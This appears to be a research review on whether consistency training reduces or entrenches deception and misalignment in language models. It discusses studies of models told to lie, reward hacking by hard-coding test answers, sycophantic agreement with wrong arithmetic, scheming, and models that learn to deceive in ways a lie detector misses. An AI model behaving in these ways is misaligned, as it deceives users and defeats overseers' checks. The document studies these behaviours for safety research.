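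Models vary widely in how steadily they lie. *Compromising Honesty and Harmlessness in Language Models via Deception Attacks* (2025) describes tests in which researchers told models to deceive and then asked a follow-up question. After an initial deceptive answer, a Gemini model deceived again in 7% of cases, GPT-4o in 81% and o1 in 91%. The shares were 4%, 71% and 69% when counting only second answers that were also consistent. The comparison isn't exact, because the instruction to deceive was in the system prompt for o1 and in the user's message for the other two. Still, a penalty on contradictions would affect most of the Gemini model's lies and a much smaller share of the others'.

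Token entropy may not be a better guide to deception than contradictions are. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) found that persuasive delivery changed average token entropy by at most 0.051 nats, so a penalty on token entropy would barely distinguish a persuasive answer from a plain one.

### What a majority vote strengthens

Reinforcement learning with an agreement reward can make either good or bad behavior more consistent. In *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Khattar, Rashid and colleagues (2026) trained five small models with a majority-vote reward on a mixture of mathematics problems and harmful requests. They conclude that training strengthened whichever response to the harmful requests was already dominant, refusal or compliance. The models also improved less at mathematics than when trained on mathematics alone.

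In one important exception, a model that mostly complied before training almost always refused afterward. The researchers' explanation for why refusals generally gained more may also apply here. Their vote compares only the end of each response, and refusals tend to end in the same words, whereas harmful answers end in many different ways. A response that usually ends the same way can therefore win the vote even if it is less common, just as "I don't know" can win against several different answers. Similarly, a flat denial could win against more frequent admissions that vary in wording. Grouping answers by meaning, as semantic entropy does, would prevent this failure.

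### Consistency training on misaligned models

Africa and Mani, in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested 108 models that they had deliberately misaligned, made from seven open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They used supervised fine-tuning to produce four kinds of misbehavior:

- *Reward hacking* means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored, for instance by hard-coding the answers to test cases.
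- *Emergent misalignment* is broadly harmful behavior that appears after narrow training, in this case on risky financial advice.
- The sycophantic models learned from about 20 examples to confirm users' correct arithmetic, and then confirmed wrong arithmetic as well.
- Models with a *spurious correlation* learned to treat restaurant reviews as positive if they mention the ambiance.

They then applied seven methods. Five fine-tune the misaligned model on its own answers to new prompts. The first picks the most probable of three answers, and the second has a separate model choose among three. The third keeps an answer only if it agrees with the model's answer in another format. In the fourth, the model revises a draft, and in the fifth, it scores its own answer. The other two methods, BCT and ACT, use paired prompts. BCT penalizes differences between the model's outputs, and ACT penalizes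 differences between its activations. Several of the seven methods therefore don't penalize disagreement directly.

The table shows how often each kind of misbehavior fell across all seven methods, and the average change in percentage points.

| Misbehavior | Runs in which it fell | Change, five methods using the model's own answers | Change, ACT | Change, BCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 63% | −9.1 | −55.2 | −48.5 |
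| Emergent misalignment | 72% | −1.8 | −17.2 | −17.5 |
| Spurious correlation | 50% | −0.3 | +9.5 | −13.2 |
| Sycophancy | 25% | +4.2 | +18.8 | +10.0 |

In the other 75% of runs, sycophancy either rose or stayed the same. The sycophantic models agreed with 78% of wrong answers on average before consistency training, so some had little room to get worse.

The large changes under ACT and BCT may partly reflect damage to the models. After training, they scored 28% and 26% on MMLU, a general knowledge test on which guessing gives 25%. A model that scores this low may no longer be able to carry out a reward hack, and agreeing with a user's arithmetic may be easier for it than correcting it.

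### Why did some misbehavior fall?

Africa and Mani offer a theory for methods that generate k answers, score each one and train on the best. Let η(s) be the chance that an answer with score s is misaligned. The highest of k scores tends to exceed the score of a single answer. So if η rises with s, selection makes misaligned answers more common, and the effect grows with k. If η falls with s, selection makes them rarer.

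Suppose half of a model's answers score high and half score low, and 60% of the high-scoring answers are misaligned, compared with 20% of the low-scoring ones. The model then misbehaves 40% of the time. With three answers, the best one scores high unless all three score low, which happens one time in eight. The selected answers are therefore misaligned

7/8 × 60% + 1/8 × 20% = 55%

of the time. If the score is the model's confidence, selection favors deception when the model is more confident in its lies than in its honest answers.

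In the experiments, however, η usually varied by less than ten points between the lowest-scoring and highest-scoring answers, so selection should have had little effect. In a test on reward hacking, generating a single answer per prompt, which leaves nothing to select, reduced misbehavior about as much as generating up to 16. The researchers conclude that the main cause was probably the overall difference between the new training answers and the model's usual output.

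A control experiment supports this for reward hacking and emergent misalignment. The researchers fine-tuned four of the models on their own greedy answers, with no scoring, selection or agreement check. Reward hacking fell in 70% of these runs and emergent misalignment in 80%, results similar to or better than those of most of the consistency methods. Training a model on its own answers can therefore reduce both without any pressure for consistency.

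Sycophancy fell by 0.7 points on average in the control but rose by 4 to 8 points with four of the five methods that use the model's own answers. This suggests that choosing or revising answers contributes to sycophancy. The evidence is weak, because only the method that checks agreement between formats caused a significantly larger increase than the control in direct comparisons (p = 0.042), and because most of the methods sampled their answers at random while the control used greedy decoding.

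The increase in sycophancy also came mostly from one model. With the same five methods, sycophancy rose by 19.8 points in Llama-3.1-8B, a base model, but fell by 0.2 points in its instruction-tuned version. Since the average increase over the five smaller models was about 4 points, the changes in the other three must have averaged close to zero. These results give little reason to expect a large increase in an instruction-tuned chat model.

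### How far do the results extend to deception?

Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training suppresses brittle behavior and strengthens coherent behavior. Sycophantic answers followed a fixed pattern of approval and praise, while reward hacks took many forms. The KL divergence between the answers of 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter models was also about ten times as high for reward hacking as for sycophancy. This difference resembles the one between unsteady and steady deception, but comparing two models only indirectly measures how steadily one model behaves.

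The pattern also changed with model size. In all ten runs with 70-billion-parameter models, reward hacking rose, by 23 points on average, and emergent misalignment fell. The researchers suggest that larger models may carry out reward hacks more coherently. That would fit their theory, but they ran each condition only once at this size.

Several figures in the paper conflict:

- The text gives a total of 602 runs, but the counts for the four kinds of misbehavior add up to 682. The text counts 80 runs with ACT and BCT, while the tables imply 160.
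- For two of the methods, the share of runs in which reward hacking fell is 74% in one place and 80% in another.
- Some tests on reward hacking list a starting rate of 22.78% and then report a fall of 39 points, which is impossible. Another table puts the average starting rate at 76.1%.
- For the five methods that use the model's own answers, average MMLU scores are about 52% when sorted by method but about 33% when sorted by model, although both tables cover 482 runs.
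- Scores on StrongREJECT, a test of compliance with harmful requests, rose in 489 of 494 runs. One passage correctly treats the rise as a loss of safety, and another describes it as safety restored.

These conflicts make the size of the effects uncertain, but they don't by themselves overturn the finding that reward hacking fell more often than sycophancy did.

The experiments used only supervised fine-tuning, so they don't show what a stability term does in reinforcement learning. They also did not test scheming, in which a model hides its goals from its developers. The researchers expect scheming to be coherent and therefore likely to survive consistency training. Of the four behaviors, sycophancy is perhaps the closest to deception, but a model that confirms wrong arithmetic is deceptive only if it internally represents the answer as wrong.

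### Removing the lie or only its visible sign

A model can contradict itself less without becoming more honest, because only some lies produce contradictions. Training against a sign of a behavior can remove the sign and leave the behavior in place. For example, bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) made models less likely to mention a cue that had changed their answer. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) used a lie detector to label training data and found that the resulting models were either mostly honest or mostly deceptive in ways the detector missed, depending on the detector's accuracy, the amount of exploration and the strength of the KL penalty.

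To tell the two outcomes apart, a developer has to compare what a model says with what it represents as true. The text alone may not be enough, since *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) shows that the same denial of a hidden goal can be a lie from one model and honest from another. One option is to ask the same question with and without an incentive to lie. If the model tells an engineer that the battery overheats but denies it to customers, the denial is probably a lie, even if the model repeats it consistently.

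This comparison also suggests a more useful kind of consistency training, which would penalize differences between the model's answers under two prompts. The penalty would act on a lie that never varies under one prompt but differs from the answer under the other. The developer would have to use the honest answer as the fixed target, because the model could otherwise remove the difference by lying to the engineer as well. The method also wouldn't work if the model already tells the same lie under both prompts, since there would be no difference to penalize.
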